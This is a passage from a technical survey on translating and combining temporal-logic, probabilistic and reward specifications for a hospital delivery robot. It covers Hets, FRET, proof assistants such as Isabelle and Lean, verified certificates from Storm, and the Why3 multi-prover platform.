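The Heterogeneous Tool Set, or Hets, implements these ideas. Mossakowski, Maeder and Lüttich describe it in the proceedings of the *4th International Verification Workshop*, edited by Beckert (2007). Its core is a graph whose nodes are logics and whose arrows are translations. Each logic has a parser and a checker for its sentences. In 2007, only three also had provers: propositional logic, a first-order logic connected to several automatic provers, and the higher-order logic of the proof assistant Isabelle. To prove something in any other logic, a user picks a path of translations to one of these three. Hets suggests the shortest path, which is not always the best, and assumes that every translation on the path meets the extra condition above.

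Their example is a table for reasoning about regions in space, which lists what follows when, say, region A touches B and B lies inside C. Such tables are easy to get wrong, and the researchers had found mistakes in published ones. They split the proof in two. Four lemmas connect the geometry of discs to a few simple axioms, and proving them required higher-order logic and a person working in Isabelle. The other 95 theorems follow from the axioms in first-order logic, and SPASS proved them automatically. The researchers could have done every proof in higher-order logic, but a person would have had to guide many more of them.

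Hets assigns each proof obligation to one tool. *HeteroGenius* (Giménez, Moscato and colleagues, 2014) presents a framework in which users can change languages within a single proof and use a counterexample finder to check whether the current goal is worth attempting.

The 2007 list of logics has no LTL, PCTL or STL. Someone would have to define each as an institution and prove the translations correct before Hets could help the hospital. The combined logic in Hets is also deliberately "flat", meaning that it accepts sentences from every logic in the graph but none that mix parts from two of them.

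### Routes for the four requirements

The table lists the routes that matter for the robot.

| From | To | Kind | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurses, LTL | PCTL*, with probability 1 | Exact | One-way for "eventually" without a deadline |
| Insurer, PCTL | PCTL* | Exact | None |
| Insurer, PCTL | LTL | Impossible | "Never a collision" implies the bound |
| Engineer, STL | LTL over samples | One-way | A known limit on acceleration |
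| Engineer, STL | Differential dynamic logic | Exact | No "until", no nested timed operators |
| Manager, reward bound | Any condition on single runs | Impossible | A PCTL formula can imply the bound |
| Insurer, PCTL | Reward bound | Exact | Reward of 1 at the first collision |
| LTL | Discounted reward fixed in advance | Impossible in general | Fine when the model is known |

PCTL\* drops PCTL's rule that a probability operator must stand directly around every temporal operator. Inside P≥p[…], one may write any LTL formula, and its basic parts may themselves be formulas about probabilities. For example, a hospital could write P≥0.95 [F G P≤0.001 [F≤10 collision]], which neither LTL nor PCTL allows. This formula requires that, with probability at least 0.95, the robot eventually reaches a stage after which the risk of a collision in the next ten seconds never exceeds 0.001.

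The nurses and the insurer can share one formula:

P≥1 [G ¬(isolation ∧ red)] ∧ P≤0.01 [F≤600 collision].

The insurer's half is unchanged, but in the nurses' half "probability 1" replaces "every run". As shown earlier, this changes the meaning of requirements such as F delivered but not of the nurses' rule.

LTL can't express the insurer's bound because robots with the same set of possible runs can collide at different rates. The conjunction rule can't establish the bound for the same reason. An LTL proof that no run has a collision would imply the bound, but few real robots could satisfy that property.

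*Automata.* A tool that works with probabilities checks an LTL formula by first turning it into an automaton. Suppose the nurses add that the robot, once it has been in the isolation room, must not enter a ward before it has gone through the disinfection bay:

G (isolation → ¬(¬disinfected U ward)).

The automaton needs three states, "clean", "contaminated" and "failed". It starts in "clean" and reads the labels of each state the robot passes through. The label "isolation" moves it to "contaminated". From there "disinfected" moves it back to "clean", and "ward" moves it to "failed", where it stays.

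The tool then takes the product of the automaton and the model. Each state of the product is a pair (s, q) of a model state and an automaton state. The product moves from (s, q) to (s′, q′) with the model's probability of going from s to s′ if the automaton goes from q to q′ on reading the labels of s′, and with probability 0 otherwise.

Suppose every trip takes the robot through the corridor, and on a tenth of trips it visits the isolation room first. From the corridor, it enters a ward with probability 0.02 and the disinfection bay with probability 0.98. In the model, "corridor" is one state, which doesn't record where the robot has been. The product has two copies of it, (corridor, clean) and (corridor, contaminated), and only the second can lead to "failed". The probability of breaking the rule is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002.

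This translation is exact because the automaton is deterministic, so each run of the model corresponds to one run of the product with the same probability. For formulas such as G F docked, which no finite run can prove or disprove, the tool finds groups of product states that a run can never leave and adds up the probabilities of ending in a group that satisfies the formula. However, the size of the automaton can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

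An LTL tool can check the engineer's limit of 1.5 m/s if someone defines a label "slow" that is true when the sampled speed is at most 1.4 m/s, the tightened threshold derived earlier. If G slow holds, the robot stays within the engineer's limit at every instant. The converse fails, because a robot driving steadily at 1.45 m/s obeys the limit but violates G slow.

A second formula helps to interpret such a failure by checking whether any sample exceeds 1.5 m/s, in which case the robot has certainly broken the limit. With both formulas, the robot meets the requirement if its highest sample is 1.38 m/s and violates it if the highest is 1.52 m/s, but the result is undecided if the highest is 1.45 m/s. The translation is exact only for signals that stay constant between samples.

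Tighter thresholds suit formulas in which a comparison has to hold throughout an interval. F[0,5] (speed ≤ 0.1) needs no margin, because a single sample at or below 0.1 m/s within the interval is enough to satisfy it. Tightening its threshold would only make the proof harder.

Ahmad and Jeannin's signal temporal dynamic logic goes in the other direction, from STL to differential dynamic logic, which has an established proof method for physical systems. The system is written as a program made of assignments, tests, differential equations, choices, sequences and loops. The formula [α] G[a,b] φ means that φ holds from time a to time b on every run of program α. The condition φ must apply to single states, which excludes "until" and nested timed operators.

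The rules break the program into parts. For a sequence "α, then β", they add a clock q that times α. During α, φ must hold from a to the smaller of b and q, and during β it must hold for the rest of the interval. If the robot's outward journey takes 240 s, the engineer's G[0,600] becomes a limit over the 240 seconds of the journey and another over the first 360 seconds of whatever follows. After enough such steps, no timed operators remain, and the rest of the proof uses the ordinary rules of differential dynamic logic. Ahmad and Jeannin prove the rules sound. All but two are equivalences, and those two handle loops by induction.

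They also had to decide how to treat runs that end before time b. They considered counting these runs as failures, but then almost no program would satisfy a requirement about all its runs. Instead, they defined [α] G[a,b] φ to cover only runs that last at least until b. As a result, if every hospital trip ends in under 600 seconds, the engineer's formula holds however fast the robot drives. The modeller can prevent this by extending every trip to 600 seconds with the robot at rest.

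### Why an average is not a condition on single runs

A manager's requirement that the mean trip time be at most 8 minutes cannot be translated into LTL, STL or any other logic of single runs. A translation would be a condition that all of a robot's runs meet exactly when its mean trip time is at most 8 minutes. A robot whose trips take 2 or 14 minutes with equal chance has a mean of 8, so both kinds of trip would have to meet the condition. But then a robot that takes 14 minutes on every trip would also pass, although its mean is 14.

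A bound on the probability of one set of runs can't express the requirement that a robot's mean trip time be at most 8 minutes. Suppose it could, so that the mean is at most 8 exactly when the trips in some set T have probability at least p, with p above 0. A robot that always takes the same time passes exactly when that time is at most 8 minutes, so T must consist of the trips of at most 8 minutes. A robot whose trips take 2 or 14 minutes with equal probability has a mean of 8, so it passes. Half its trips are in T, so p is at most 0.5. But then a robot whose trips take 2 or 100 minutes with equal probability would also pass, even though its mean is 51.

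Some translations hold in only one direction. No trip of the hospital robot exceeds 600 seconds, so if at least 75% of trips end within 200 seconds, the mean trip time is at most 0.75 × 200 + 0.25 × 600 = 300 seconds. The PCTL formula P≥0.75 [F≤200 ended] therefore implies the manager's R≤300 [F ended], and a tool that doesn't support rewards could check the PCTL formula instead. The converse doesn't hold. In the earlier case, where 60% of trips take 100 seconds and 40% take 600, the mean is exactly 300 seconds but the PCTL formula fails.

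An exact translation needs a logic that can add probabilities. For a trip that takes a whole number of seconds, the mean duration is the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the probability that the trip lasts longer than k seconds. For the door that opens with probability 0.9 per try, the same sum is 1 + 0.1 + 0.01 + …, or 10/9 tries, as before. PCTL can bound each term but cannot add them. Tools such as PRISM instead provide a separate reward operator that can be used alongside probability formulas. The manager's requirement can therefore be written in the same property language as the others, without being translated into their logic.

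### Turning temporal logic into rewards

People who train policies are drawn to the opposite translation, from formulas to rewards, because reinforcement learning needs a reward. This translation is exact for some requirements. If the model gives a reward of 1 at the first collision and 0 otherwise, the expected total reward over 600 steps equals the probability of a collision in those steps, and the insurer's limit becomes an expected total of at most 0.01. The two limits still need separate rewards, as in a multi-objective query, because a single sum of collisions and seconds can't enforce both.

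For an LTL formula without a deadline, a tool that has the model can do the same with the product automaton, giving a reward of 1 when a run enters a group of states that ensures the formula is satisfied. A learner doesn't have the model, so it can't identify those groups. Learners also usually discount later rewards, which can reverse the ranking of two policies.

Suppose the requirement is F delivered, the reward is 1 at the first delivery, and the discount is 0.99 per second. One policy always delivers after 300 seconds, for a discounted value of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. Another delivers after 10 seconds with probability 0.1 and otherwise gets stuck forever, for a value of 0.1 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.090. Maximizing discounted reward therefore selects the policy that fails nine times out of ten. A discount of 0.9999 fixes this case, but the problem returns if the journey is longer or the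 policies' success probabilities are closer, so no discount chosen in advance works for every environment.

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) study translations from logical specifications to rewards in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*. They consider reductions that a learner can carry out without knowing the transition probabilities, and ask whether the best policies for the reward are also best for the formula. They prove that certain kinds of reduction from LTL to rewards can't exist.

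Yang, Littman and Carbin (2022), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, show which LTL formulas let a learner find a policy that is probably close to optimal within a number of interactions that can be bounded in advance. A learner can do this if and only if there is a fixed H such that the first H steps of every run determine whether the formula holds. F≤600 delivered meets this condition, but F delivered doesn't, because the chance of success per try can be too small to distinguish from zero within any number of interactions fixed in advance. The result assumes an unconstrained environment, so it doesn't rule out such guarantees for learners that know, for example, the number of states and a lower bound on every nonzero transition probability.

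*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation to Average Rewards* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives a later, more favourable result. It translates every LTL objective into a long-run average reward, using finite memory, in a way that preserves the best policies. A learner can then approach the best policy in the limit, though Yang and colleagues' theorem still rules out, in general, a guarantee after any particular number of trips. But hospital trips last at most 600 seconds, so such a guarantee is possible for all four parties' requirements.

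### From a sentence to several formulas

Stakeholders who find formulas hard to write could agree on sentences instead. NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) accepts requirements in a restricted English with fixed fields for the component, scope (such as a mode of operation), condition, timing and response. The nurses could write "The robot shall always satisfy !(isolation & red)", in which "!" means "not" and "&" means "and".

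FRET produces several formulas from one sentence, for use in different tools. Model checkers usually take future-time formulas, which describe what must happen from now on. Runtime monitors work better with past-time formulas, whose truth at each moment depends only on what has already happened. For example, the future-time version of "Every command gets a report within 5 seconds" requires a report within 5 seconds after each command, while the past-time version requires that, at every moment, no unanswered command is more than 5 seconds old.

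Two formulas generated from one sentence are useful only if they mean the same thing. In *Automated Formalization of Structured Natural Language Requirements* (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, 2021), the types of four fields (scope, condition, timing and response) determine a requirement's meaning. Each combination of types is a template with a definition in a graphical logic of time intervals. For every template, the researchers tested the generated formulas extensively against the definition and proved the past-time and future-time versions equivalent.

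The checks complement each other, since a proof of equivalence would miss a mistake that both versions share, while tests cover only the runs someone tried. In *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements*, Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022) later closed the remaining gap by giving the language a mathematical semantics and proving in the proof assistant PVS that it matches the formulas FRET generates. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* extends the tool to sentences with probabilities, so it could also cover the insurer's requirements. Researchers have also used FRET on an inspection rover.

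These checks start from the structured sentence, so a sentence that doesn't express what the nurses meant would pass all of them.

Language models can translate requirements from ordinary English, but existing benchmarks test only part of that task. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (2025) finds that current systems score nearly perfectly on these benchmarks, which check only the logical structure of the formula. They don't test whether the system can attach each label to the right thing in a new environment, and the test data often supply that mapping. For the nurses, the hard part may be this mapping, such as whether "isolation" covers the anteroom and whether "red" includes a flashing light.

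*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) tries to control translation errors by building each formula from a language model's answers to a series of questions. It estimates how uncertain each answer is and asks a person for help when the uncertainty is too high. The user chooses the success rate, but that rate is an average over sentences like the ones used for calibration, so a hospital whose staff phrase things differently can't rely on it. The errors also add up. At 95% per sentence, the chance that all four parties' formulas are right could be as low as 80%, which is far too low for a proof that depends on them. A simple safeguard is to translate each sentence several times, use a model checker to look for runs on which the formulas disagree, and show those runs to the party who wrote the sentence.

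### A common substrate, and the case against one language

The UK's Safeguarded AI programme wants a foundation that makes such translations routine. Ammann reports that faster progress in AI led the programme to move £18 million, once meant for fine-tuning models, towards its tools. For the theory behind those tools, the 2026 thesis aims at a "common substrate", in which people can express and combine specialised modelling languages such as differential equations, Markov processes and Petri nets. It is meant to hold three kinds of object:

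- *Models.* States need not be finite or discrete. Behaviour may be deterministic, random or open. The substrate should also represent both uncertainty with known odds and uncertainty with none, like the choice between a quiet and a busy corridor.
- *Requirements.* These include formulas in probabilistic temporal logic and comparisons with doing nothing, such as a limit on how much the robot adds to the risk of harm. A comparison of that kind concerns two models at once, so a PCTL formula about one model can't express it.
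- *Certificates.* The thesis lists several forms that evidence can take, from the proofs that logical solvers output to learned functions that bound where a system can go.

The programme is based on category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures map to one another and compose. Institutions are also defined using category theory. Ammann compares the programme's ambition to that of the relational model of 1970, which became the basis for the database language SQL. The planned output is a reference definition with formal semantics, ways to compose models, a storage format and a library of results about composition.

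That is a plan, and the programme ends in late 2027. ARIA, which funds the programme, lists theory projects on its website with quite different starting points, including string diagrams, event structures, Petri nets and several kinds of categorical semantics. Choosing among them, or showing that they agree, is also a translation problem. The thesis gives no worked example that combines requirements in LTL, PCTL, STL and rewards in one system.

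Ammann rejects the simpler option of picking one existing language because it would limit the applications from the start. In Beckert's proceedings, Mossakowski, Maeder and Lüttich go further, arguing that a combination of all the logics in use would be unmanageable and might be inconsistent. They propose looking, for each proof, for a logic that covers just the languages involved and has the best tools. With ten languages, translating each into a hub takes ten translations, while direct translations between every ordered pair could take up to 90. A graph like that of Hets also avoids most of the 90, because translations compose.

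One-way translations can be chained only when their implications run in the same direction. Suppose the sampled formula with the 1.4 m/s threshold implies the engineer's limit. If a third formula implies the sampled one, proving the third is enough. If the sampled formula instead implies the third, proving the third does not establish the engineer's limit. A common language wouldn't remove this problem, because the gap between samples and continuous time is the same in any notation.

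Richer languages also take more computation to check. A tool can check the nurses' rule in time proportional to the size of the model, but checking an arbitrary PCTL* formula on a model with open choices can take time doubly exponential in the formula's length. If a hospital wrote all its requirements in the most expressive language available, it would want software that detects simple cases such as the nurses' rule and checks them with the faster algorithm. Hets already does something similar when it looks for the smallest sublogic that a problem needs.

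## Proving results from several logics in one proof assistant

One can leave all four formulas as the parties wrote them, rather than translating them, and define what each means inside a single, much stronger logic. This can be done in a proof assistant, a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs, and which checks every step of each proof. The logics of Isabelle and Lean, two widely used proof assistants, cover functions, sets, real numbers and probability, so "every run obeys this LTL formula" and "the average trip takes at most 300 seconds" can both be stated in the same language.

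Let ω be a run of the delivery robot, ωₙ its state at second n, v(ω, t) its speed at time t and D(ω) the duration of the trip. Let μ be the probability measure on runs. The four requirements are then:

- for all ω and n, not (isolation(ωₙ) and red(ωₙ));
- μ({ω : collision(ωₙ) for some n ≤ 600}) ≤ 0.01;
- for all ω and all t from 0 to 600, v(ω, t) ≤ 1.5;
- the average of D under μ is at most 300.

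The four lines joined by "and" form a single theorem, and the conjunction rule becomes a lemma that helps prove the first and third. If the model has open choices, μ depends on the environment strategy, and the second and fourth lines must hold for every strategy.

### Where a mismatch shows up

If two teams use different definitions, the proof that joins their results gets stuck where the definitions differ. For example, Hartmanns and Modderman (2026), in *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models*, give a trip that never reaches its target a total reward of zero, while Chatterjee and colleagues make it infinite in their main results. Both teams work in Isabelle. Suppose the manager has a bound of 300 seconds under the first definition and needs it under the second. The proof then requires the two averages to be equal, which can't be shown without the fact that the robot reaches its target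 with probability 1. That fact is available if the target is "ended". If the target is "delivered" and some trips fail, the proof cannot be finished, and the manager learns that the bound left out the failures.

Formal proof also exposes smaller slips. Chatterjee and colleagues' printed definition includes the target state's reward in a run's total, but their equation for the expected total gives target states a value of zero. The two agree only if target states carry no reward. A reader can overlook this, but an Isabelle proof can't use both formulas as printed, so the formal version must resolve the mismatch.

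*Formally Verified Solution Methods for Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (2022) explains how Isabelle limits the code one has to trust to check a proof. A small kernel implements the rules of inference, and every theorem has to pass through it. A large collection of other tools searches for proofs and fills in details. If a bug in one of those tools produces an invalid proof, the kernel rejects it with an error message, so the bug doesn't lead to a false theorem. The four hospital teams, by contrast, rely on four large programs, and a bug in any of them could produce a wrong verdict.

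The kernel doesn't check that a definition matches what people meant. If the nurses leave out the G, Isabelle will accept a proof of the wrong rule. The trusted base therefore includes the kernel, the model, the definitions and the final statement. The last three are short compared with the proofs, so people can realistically read them.

### LTL in Lean

Vin and Miller's LeanLTL library uses one definition for both finite and infinite runs. A run has a length, which is a positive whole number or infinity, and a function that returns a state for every step below that length and nothing afterwards. A formula is the set of runs that satisfy it. "M satisfies S" then means that S's set of runs contains M's, as it does for Rajhans and Krogh.

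Vin and Miller prove that this covers the two standard logics. For LTL they proceed as follows:

1. They define LTL formulas as a data type, together with the usual rules for when an infinite run satisfies one.
2. They write a function that turns each formula into a set of runs in LeanLTL.
3. They prove that a run satisfies the original formula if and only if it belongs to that set.

They do the same for LTL on finite runs. Both translations are exact, and Lean has checked them. The maintenance team can use the same definitions to state its rule for an endless run and for one shift's log. It can't mistake one theorem for the other, because each run includes its length.

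LeanLTL also allows arithmetic inside formulas, so it can be used to prove that "speed at most 1.4" implies "speed at most 1.5". An ordinary LTL tool treats these as two unrelated labels. In a small example from Vin and Miller, a number starts at 5 and is squared at every step, and the claim is that it never falls below 5. After applying the library's induction rule, it remains to show that n² ≥ 5 whenever n ≥ 5, which one of Lean's existing procedures for nonlinear arithmetic proves. No algorithm can decide every formula of this kind, so proofs can't be fully automated.

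On finite runs, the choice between strong and weak "next" also applies to numbers, such as "the queue at the next step". In their larger example, Vin and Miller prove that exactly one of two traffic lights at a junction is green at any time and that each turns green infinitely often. One of their assumptions, in the strong reading, is that the next queue always equals the present queue plus arrivals minus departures. No finite run satisfies this assumption, because it fails at the last step. The theorem is still useful for lights that run forever, but it gives no information about a day's log, and Lean raises no error if someone applies it to one.

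When the paper appeared in July 2025, LeanLTL had no time-bounded operators, such as F≤600, and no past operators. Vin and Miller listed both as possible additions, along with links to automatic solvers. A user can still express a time bound, because any set of runs counts as a formula, including "the runs with a collision at some step up to 600". But the steps are whole numbers and the library has no probabilities, so the engineer, the insurer and the manager would each need more than LeanLTL provides.

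### Probability and rewards in Isabelle

Isabelle has had a formalization of the insurer's logic for longer. *Verifying pCTL Model Checking* (Hölzl and Nipkow, 2012) defines Markov chains by their transition probabilities and constructs the probability measure on sets of runs. It then proves that the algorithm behind tools such as PRISM gives the right answer for every PCTL formula. These formulas include total rewards without a step limit, so they cover the manager's specification too. The proof is about the algorithm, so it doesn't rule out bugs in PRISM itself. The library has since grown to include Markov decision processes and continuous-time Markov chains (*Markov Models*, Hölzl and Nipkow, 2025).

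*Interactive verification of Markov chains* (2012) reports that verifying ZeroConf, a protocol by which devices choose network addresses, took a couple of days and about 260 lines of Isabelle. Verifying Crowds, a protocol for anonymous communication, took one person a couple of weeks and about 1,060 lines. PCTL can express the probabilities in both cases, but according to the paper, Isabelle's logic can just as easily express several rewards at once and ω-regular properties, which include every LTL formula. Isabelle can therefore express the requirements of the nurses, the insurer and the manager for the same model.

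Proofs about probability are laborious partly because the standard theory assigns probabilities to sets of infinite runs. Hartmanns and Modderman avoid that theory by adding up finite paths that end when they first reach the goal. For the door that opens with probability 0.9, the paths with one, two and three tries have probabilities 0.9, 0.09 and 0.009, and the probabilities of all such paths add up to 1. Multiplying each probability by its number of tries and adding the results gives the expected number of tries, 10/9. The hardest part of the Isabelle work was proving that such infinite sums converge. Hartmanns and Modderman argue in prose that the sums equal the standard quantities. Anyone who wants to combine these theorems with those in the older library would need to prove that equality in Isabelle.

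STL has the weakest support. Automatic tools for it exist, such as *STLSat* (2026), which checks whether any signal can satisfy a given formula, but Isabelle, Lean and Coq seem to have no established STL library comparable to the one for Markov models. Defining STL is easy, as the third line of the list above shows. The harder part is proving enough about it to make the definition useful, and relating a continuous speed curve to the states of a Markov chain. Isabelle's public archive of proofs contains differential dynamic logic, into which Ahmad and Jeannin translate part of STL, so Isabelle has most of the pieces for all four requirements, though nobody appears to have combined them. LeanLTL doesn't help here, because someone would have to prove its theorems again in Isabelle.

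### Joining two program logics

Two teams may already have large proofs in specialised tools, and redoing them in Isabelle would waste that work. *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich, Platzer and Beckert, 2026) combines the rules of such tools so that the teams can keep their existing proofs. It builds on dynamic logic, in which [p] F means that F holds in every state in which program p can end, and ⟨p⟩ F means that F holds in at least one such state.

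*Dynamic theories.* In this approach, a program logic must provide variables, basic formulas about states, and programs, where the meaning of a program is a set of pairs (state before, state after). Each formula and program may depend on only finitely many variables, and each variable must be able to change without the others. These conditions are enough to prove some rules once for every such logic. For example, if F is true before program p runs and p changes none of the variables in F, then F is still true afterward. Differential dynamic logic has been proved in Isabelle to meet the conditions.

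Lifting can then extend any dynamic theory with programs that set a variable to an arbitrary value, and with combinations of programs by sequence, choice, test and loop. The result is still a dynamic theory, so the general rules apply, and every formula that was provable before remains provable.

When two theories are combined, a state of the combined system is a pair with one state from each theory. The two halves can't influence each other at first, so the user adds formulas that link them, such as "this whole number is that real number, rounded". To pass a value from one side to the other, the combined program sets the receiving variable to an arbitrary value and then tests that the link holds, which discards values that don't satisfy it. A second round of lifting allows loops that alternate between the two languages.

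The worked example is a car that approaches a stop sign under the control of a Java program. The program stores distance and speed as whole numbers, in hundredths of the units used for the physics, and sets the acceleration. The car then moves according to differential equations for at most T seconds, and the cycle repeats. Let x be the car's position, v its speed, s the position of the sign and B the braking rate. The proof relies on the condition

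x + v²/(2B) ≤ s,

which means that the car could still stop in time by braking fully.

1. KeY, a prover for Java, shows that the program always chooses a permitted acceleration and that it brakes fully if the car is too close for its speed.
2. KeYmaera X, a prover for physical systems, shows that if the acceleration follows that rule, the condition still holds after the car has moved.
3. The Java program doesn't change the car's position, and the movement doesn't change the program's variables. By the general rule above, each result survives the other half of the cycle.
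4. The condition therefore holds after every cycle, so x never exceeds s.

The Java test for braking adds one unit to the speed and subtracts one from the distance, which leaves room for rounding. The movement may also stop after any time up to T, so the proof covers the instants between two decisions. However, the model assumes that the Java program takes no time to run, so the car stands still while the program computes. The proof would need a further argument to cover a slow processor.

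Isabelle checked only part of all this:

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Rules for dynamic theories, lifting and combination | Isabelle |
| Differential dynamic logic is a dynamic theory | Isabelle |
| Java's logic is a dynamic theory | Stated without a formal proof |
| Behaviour of the Java program | KeY |
| Movement of the car | KeYmaera X |
| Joining the two into one safety claim | On paper, with one arithmetic step in KeYmaera X |

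The pen-and-paper proof contains a mismatch that a proof assistant would catch. The main text gives the program's distance reading as the rounded value of 100(s − x), but the detailed proof in the appendix gives it as 100(x − s), which is negative until the car reaches the sign. This is probably a slip, and the argument works with the first version throughout, but one machine-checked proof couldn't contain both. The researchers conclude that proofs of this size are too big for pen and paper, and they plan to turn the Isabelle development into a practical tool.

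They also prove, on paper, that the combined rules are complete relative to the true statements that contain no programs, such as facts of arithmetic. If all of those statements can be assumed, the rules can prove every true formula about the combined system. This requires that the rules of both original logics already have this property, that ordinary formulas can describe the effect of each program, that one value can encode a finite list of values, and that the two sides can exchange whole numbers. Under these conditions, a proof never fails because of a gap in the rules for combining. Proofs are still not automatic, because no algorithm can supply every true statement of arithmetic.

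The framework can express that something bad never happens, that a program can reach a goal, that one program refines another, and that secret data don't influence public results. It can't express probabilities, since a set of pairs of states records which outcomes are possible but not how likely they are. It would therefore work for the nurses and the engineer but not for the insurer and the manager. Adding probabilities would require changes to proof rules as well as new notation. For example, in dynamic logic, [p] F and [p] G together imply [p] (F and G). With probabilities, this rule would have to change because the risk that F fails and the risk that G fails add up in the worst case.

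Other approaches put everything into one language. Tools such as Why3 encode programs in a shared intermediate language, but differential equations have no natural encoding there. The Unifying Theories of Programming, which are also available in Isabelle, give every language a meaning in one common semantics with a shared state. A single kernel can then check the whole argument, but someone must first define each language in that semantics. According to the *Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* paper, this took considerable effort for physical systems. Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic can use KeY and KeYmaera X unchanged, but both tools must then be trusted. Reuse is probably more realistic for a hospital whose teams have already finished their proofs, while a team starting from nothing has a better case for the common semantics.

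### Bringing in a result from an outside tool

The probabilities will usually come from a model checker such as Storm, because model checkers are far better than people at searching millions of states. An Isabelle user could add Storm's answer as an axiom, but this would add all of Storm to the trusted base. To avoid this, the tool can return a certificate, which is extra data about its answer. A small program that has been proved correct then uses the certificate to check the answer.

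Chatterjee and colleagues developed certificates for Markov decision processes. To certify an upper bound on the probability of a collision, the tool gives every state s a number x(s), the claimed bound. The checker tests two things:

- x(s) is 1 in every collision state.
- In every other state, for every available choice, the average of x over the next states, weighted by their probabilities, is at most x(s).

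If both hold, the probability of ever reaching a collision from s is at most x(s). The proof is the step-by-step argument for merged states, with x in place of the simpler model's values. It shows that x bounds the probability of a collision within any finite number of steps, and therefore the probability with no step limit.

The parked robot, for which value iteration returned 0.25 instead of 0.5, shows how the check works. If a tool claims 0.25 as an upper bound, the checker averages x over the three possible next states (bumped, switched off and still parked):

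0.0000005 × 1 + 0.0000005 × 0 + 0.999999 × 0.25 = 0.25000025,

which is more than 0.25, so it rejects the claim. With 0.5 the same calculation gives exactly 0.5, and the claim passes.

Some certificates are simple enough to check by hand. For the trip with 200 seconds in the busy corridor and 400 in the quiet one, the claim can be x = 0.00002b + 0.00001q, where b and q are the seconds left in each. The second test holds in every state because each second adds at most 0.00002 to the risk in the busy corridor and at most 0.00001 in the quiet one. At the start x is 0.008, which is within the insurer's limit.

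A certificate for a lower bound must also give each state a distance r to the target, because the averaging test alone can accept a false bound. For example, a robot that is switched off forever has only itself as a next state, so the average of x over its next states equals x for any x. A tool could claim that the robot will be bumped with probability 1 and still pass the test. The target has distance 0, and every other state's r must be at least 1 more than the smallest distance among its possible next states. If the bound is on the minimum probability, this must hold under every choice. The switched-off robot would need r ≥ r + 1, so its distance must be infinite. The lower bound for any state with infinite distance must be 0.

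Upper bounds on the manager's average time work much like those on probabilities, except that the time spent in the current state is added to the average. They also need distances, because otherwise the bound could be zero further seconds for a robot stuck in a lift with its clock stopped, although its trip counts as infinite.

Chatterjee and colleagues proved in Isabelle that valid certificates imply the bounds, and used Isabelle to generate an executable checker. They also extended Storm to produce certificates. The checker uses exact fractions, so rounding can't affect it, but rounding errors often made the certificates from ordinary floating-point interval iteration invalid. Always rounding in the safe direction helped, and so did smoothing, which changes the values more gradually in each iteration. Checking the certificates also exposed bugs in the new code during development.

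They tested the method with a limit of 15 minutes and 16 GB of memory per run. Exact calculation, or interval iteration with both remedies, produced valid certificates for 396 of 447 benchmark problems. (The two sets of problems that the paper describes add up to 437, so one of these figures is off.) The costs were moderate:

| Step | Measured cost |
|---|---|
| Producing a certificate, exact calculation | Usually up to 2 times the normal running time |
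| Producing a certificate, interval iteration | Typically 1.5 to 4 times the normal running time |
| Adding the verified check to exact calculation | Roughly doubles the running time again; some problems no longer finish |
| Checking about 100,000 states | A few seconds |
| Checking about 1 million states | Usually under 30 seconds |
| Producing a certificate for more than 10 million states | Usually doesn't finish |

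The checker spends much of its time reading the files, so a better file format should help. For a hospital robot with a few hundred thousand states, this overhead is small compared with the effort of building the model.

Even with a certificate, the user has to trust Storm to build the right decision process from a description in PRISM's language. Nobody has verified that step, the export of the files or the program that reads them. If the description uses 0.1-second steps by mistake, the certificate will be valid for the wrong model. To use the result in a joint theorem, someone has to show that the exported decision process is the one in the Isabelle theorem about the nurses' rule. Running the generated checker outside Isabelle doesn't by itself produce an Isabelle theorem, so the user has to either repeat the check inside Isabelle, which may be slow, or trust the generated program.

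For the nurses' rule, the stronger condition from the earlier induction proof can serve as the certificate. Chatterjee and colleagues leave extending the probabilistic certificates to properties such as G F docked for future work.

The insurer's 299 clean simulated trips have no such certificate. A proof assistant can check the statistical theorem that gives 95% confidence from 299 clean independent trips, but a person has to vouch that the trips were independent and that the testers reported every batch.

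## Platforms that pass one problem to many provers

Proof assistants can recheck certificates, but many tools don't produce any. A multi-prover platform instead accepts the answers of existing provers. The user writes the problem once, and the platform splits it into statements to prove, translates each one for several provers, runs the provers and merges their answers. The trusted base therefore includes the translations, the merging rule and all provers whose answers the platform accepts.

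### From one source to many provers

*Why3*, by Bobot, Filliâtre and colleagues, describes a platform that is mainly a front end for other people's provers. Its own specification language is a first-order logic extended with features such as recursive definitions. Its basic unit of work is the proof task, a list of definitions and assumptions that ends with one statement to prove, called the goal.

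The induction argument for the nurses' rule makes a small example. Its strengthened condition is that r ≤ g whenever the robot is in the isolation room, where r is the number of seconds the robot still needs to get out and g the number of seconds of green light left. The argument produces four goals:

1. The condition holds at the start, when the robot is in the pharmacy.
2. The robot enters the room only if r ≤ g.
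3. If r ≤ g, and one second later r′ = r − 1 and g′ = g − 1, then r′ ≤ g′.
4. If the robot is in the room, so that r is at least 1, and r ≤ g, then the light isn't red.

Suppose the engineer sends the third goal to Z3. Z3 is an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, where the formulas may include arithmetic. Why3 has a configuration file for each prover, called a driver, which controls the translation. The driver for Z3 has four jobs:

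- It lists the transformations that remove whatever Z3's logic lacks, such as inductive definitions.
- It matches Why3's symbols with Z3's own, for example for integer addition, and drops axioms that Z3 already knows, such as a + b = b + a.
- It names the component that prints the task in Z3's syntax.
- It gives text patterns for interpreting the answer.

The last job needs some care because Z3 looks for values that make formulas true. It therefore receives the assumptions together with the negation of the goal, here r ≤ g and r − 1 > g − 1. No numbers satisfy both, so Z3 returns "unsat", which the driver translates to "valid". If someone swapped the patterns for "sat" and "unsat", Why3 would record as proved every false goal that Z3 refutes.

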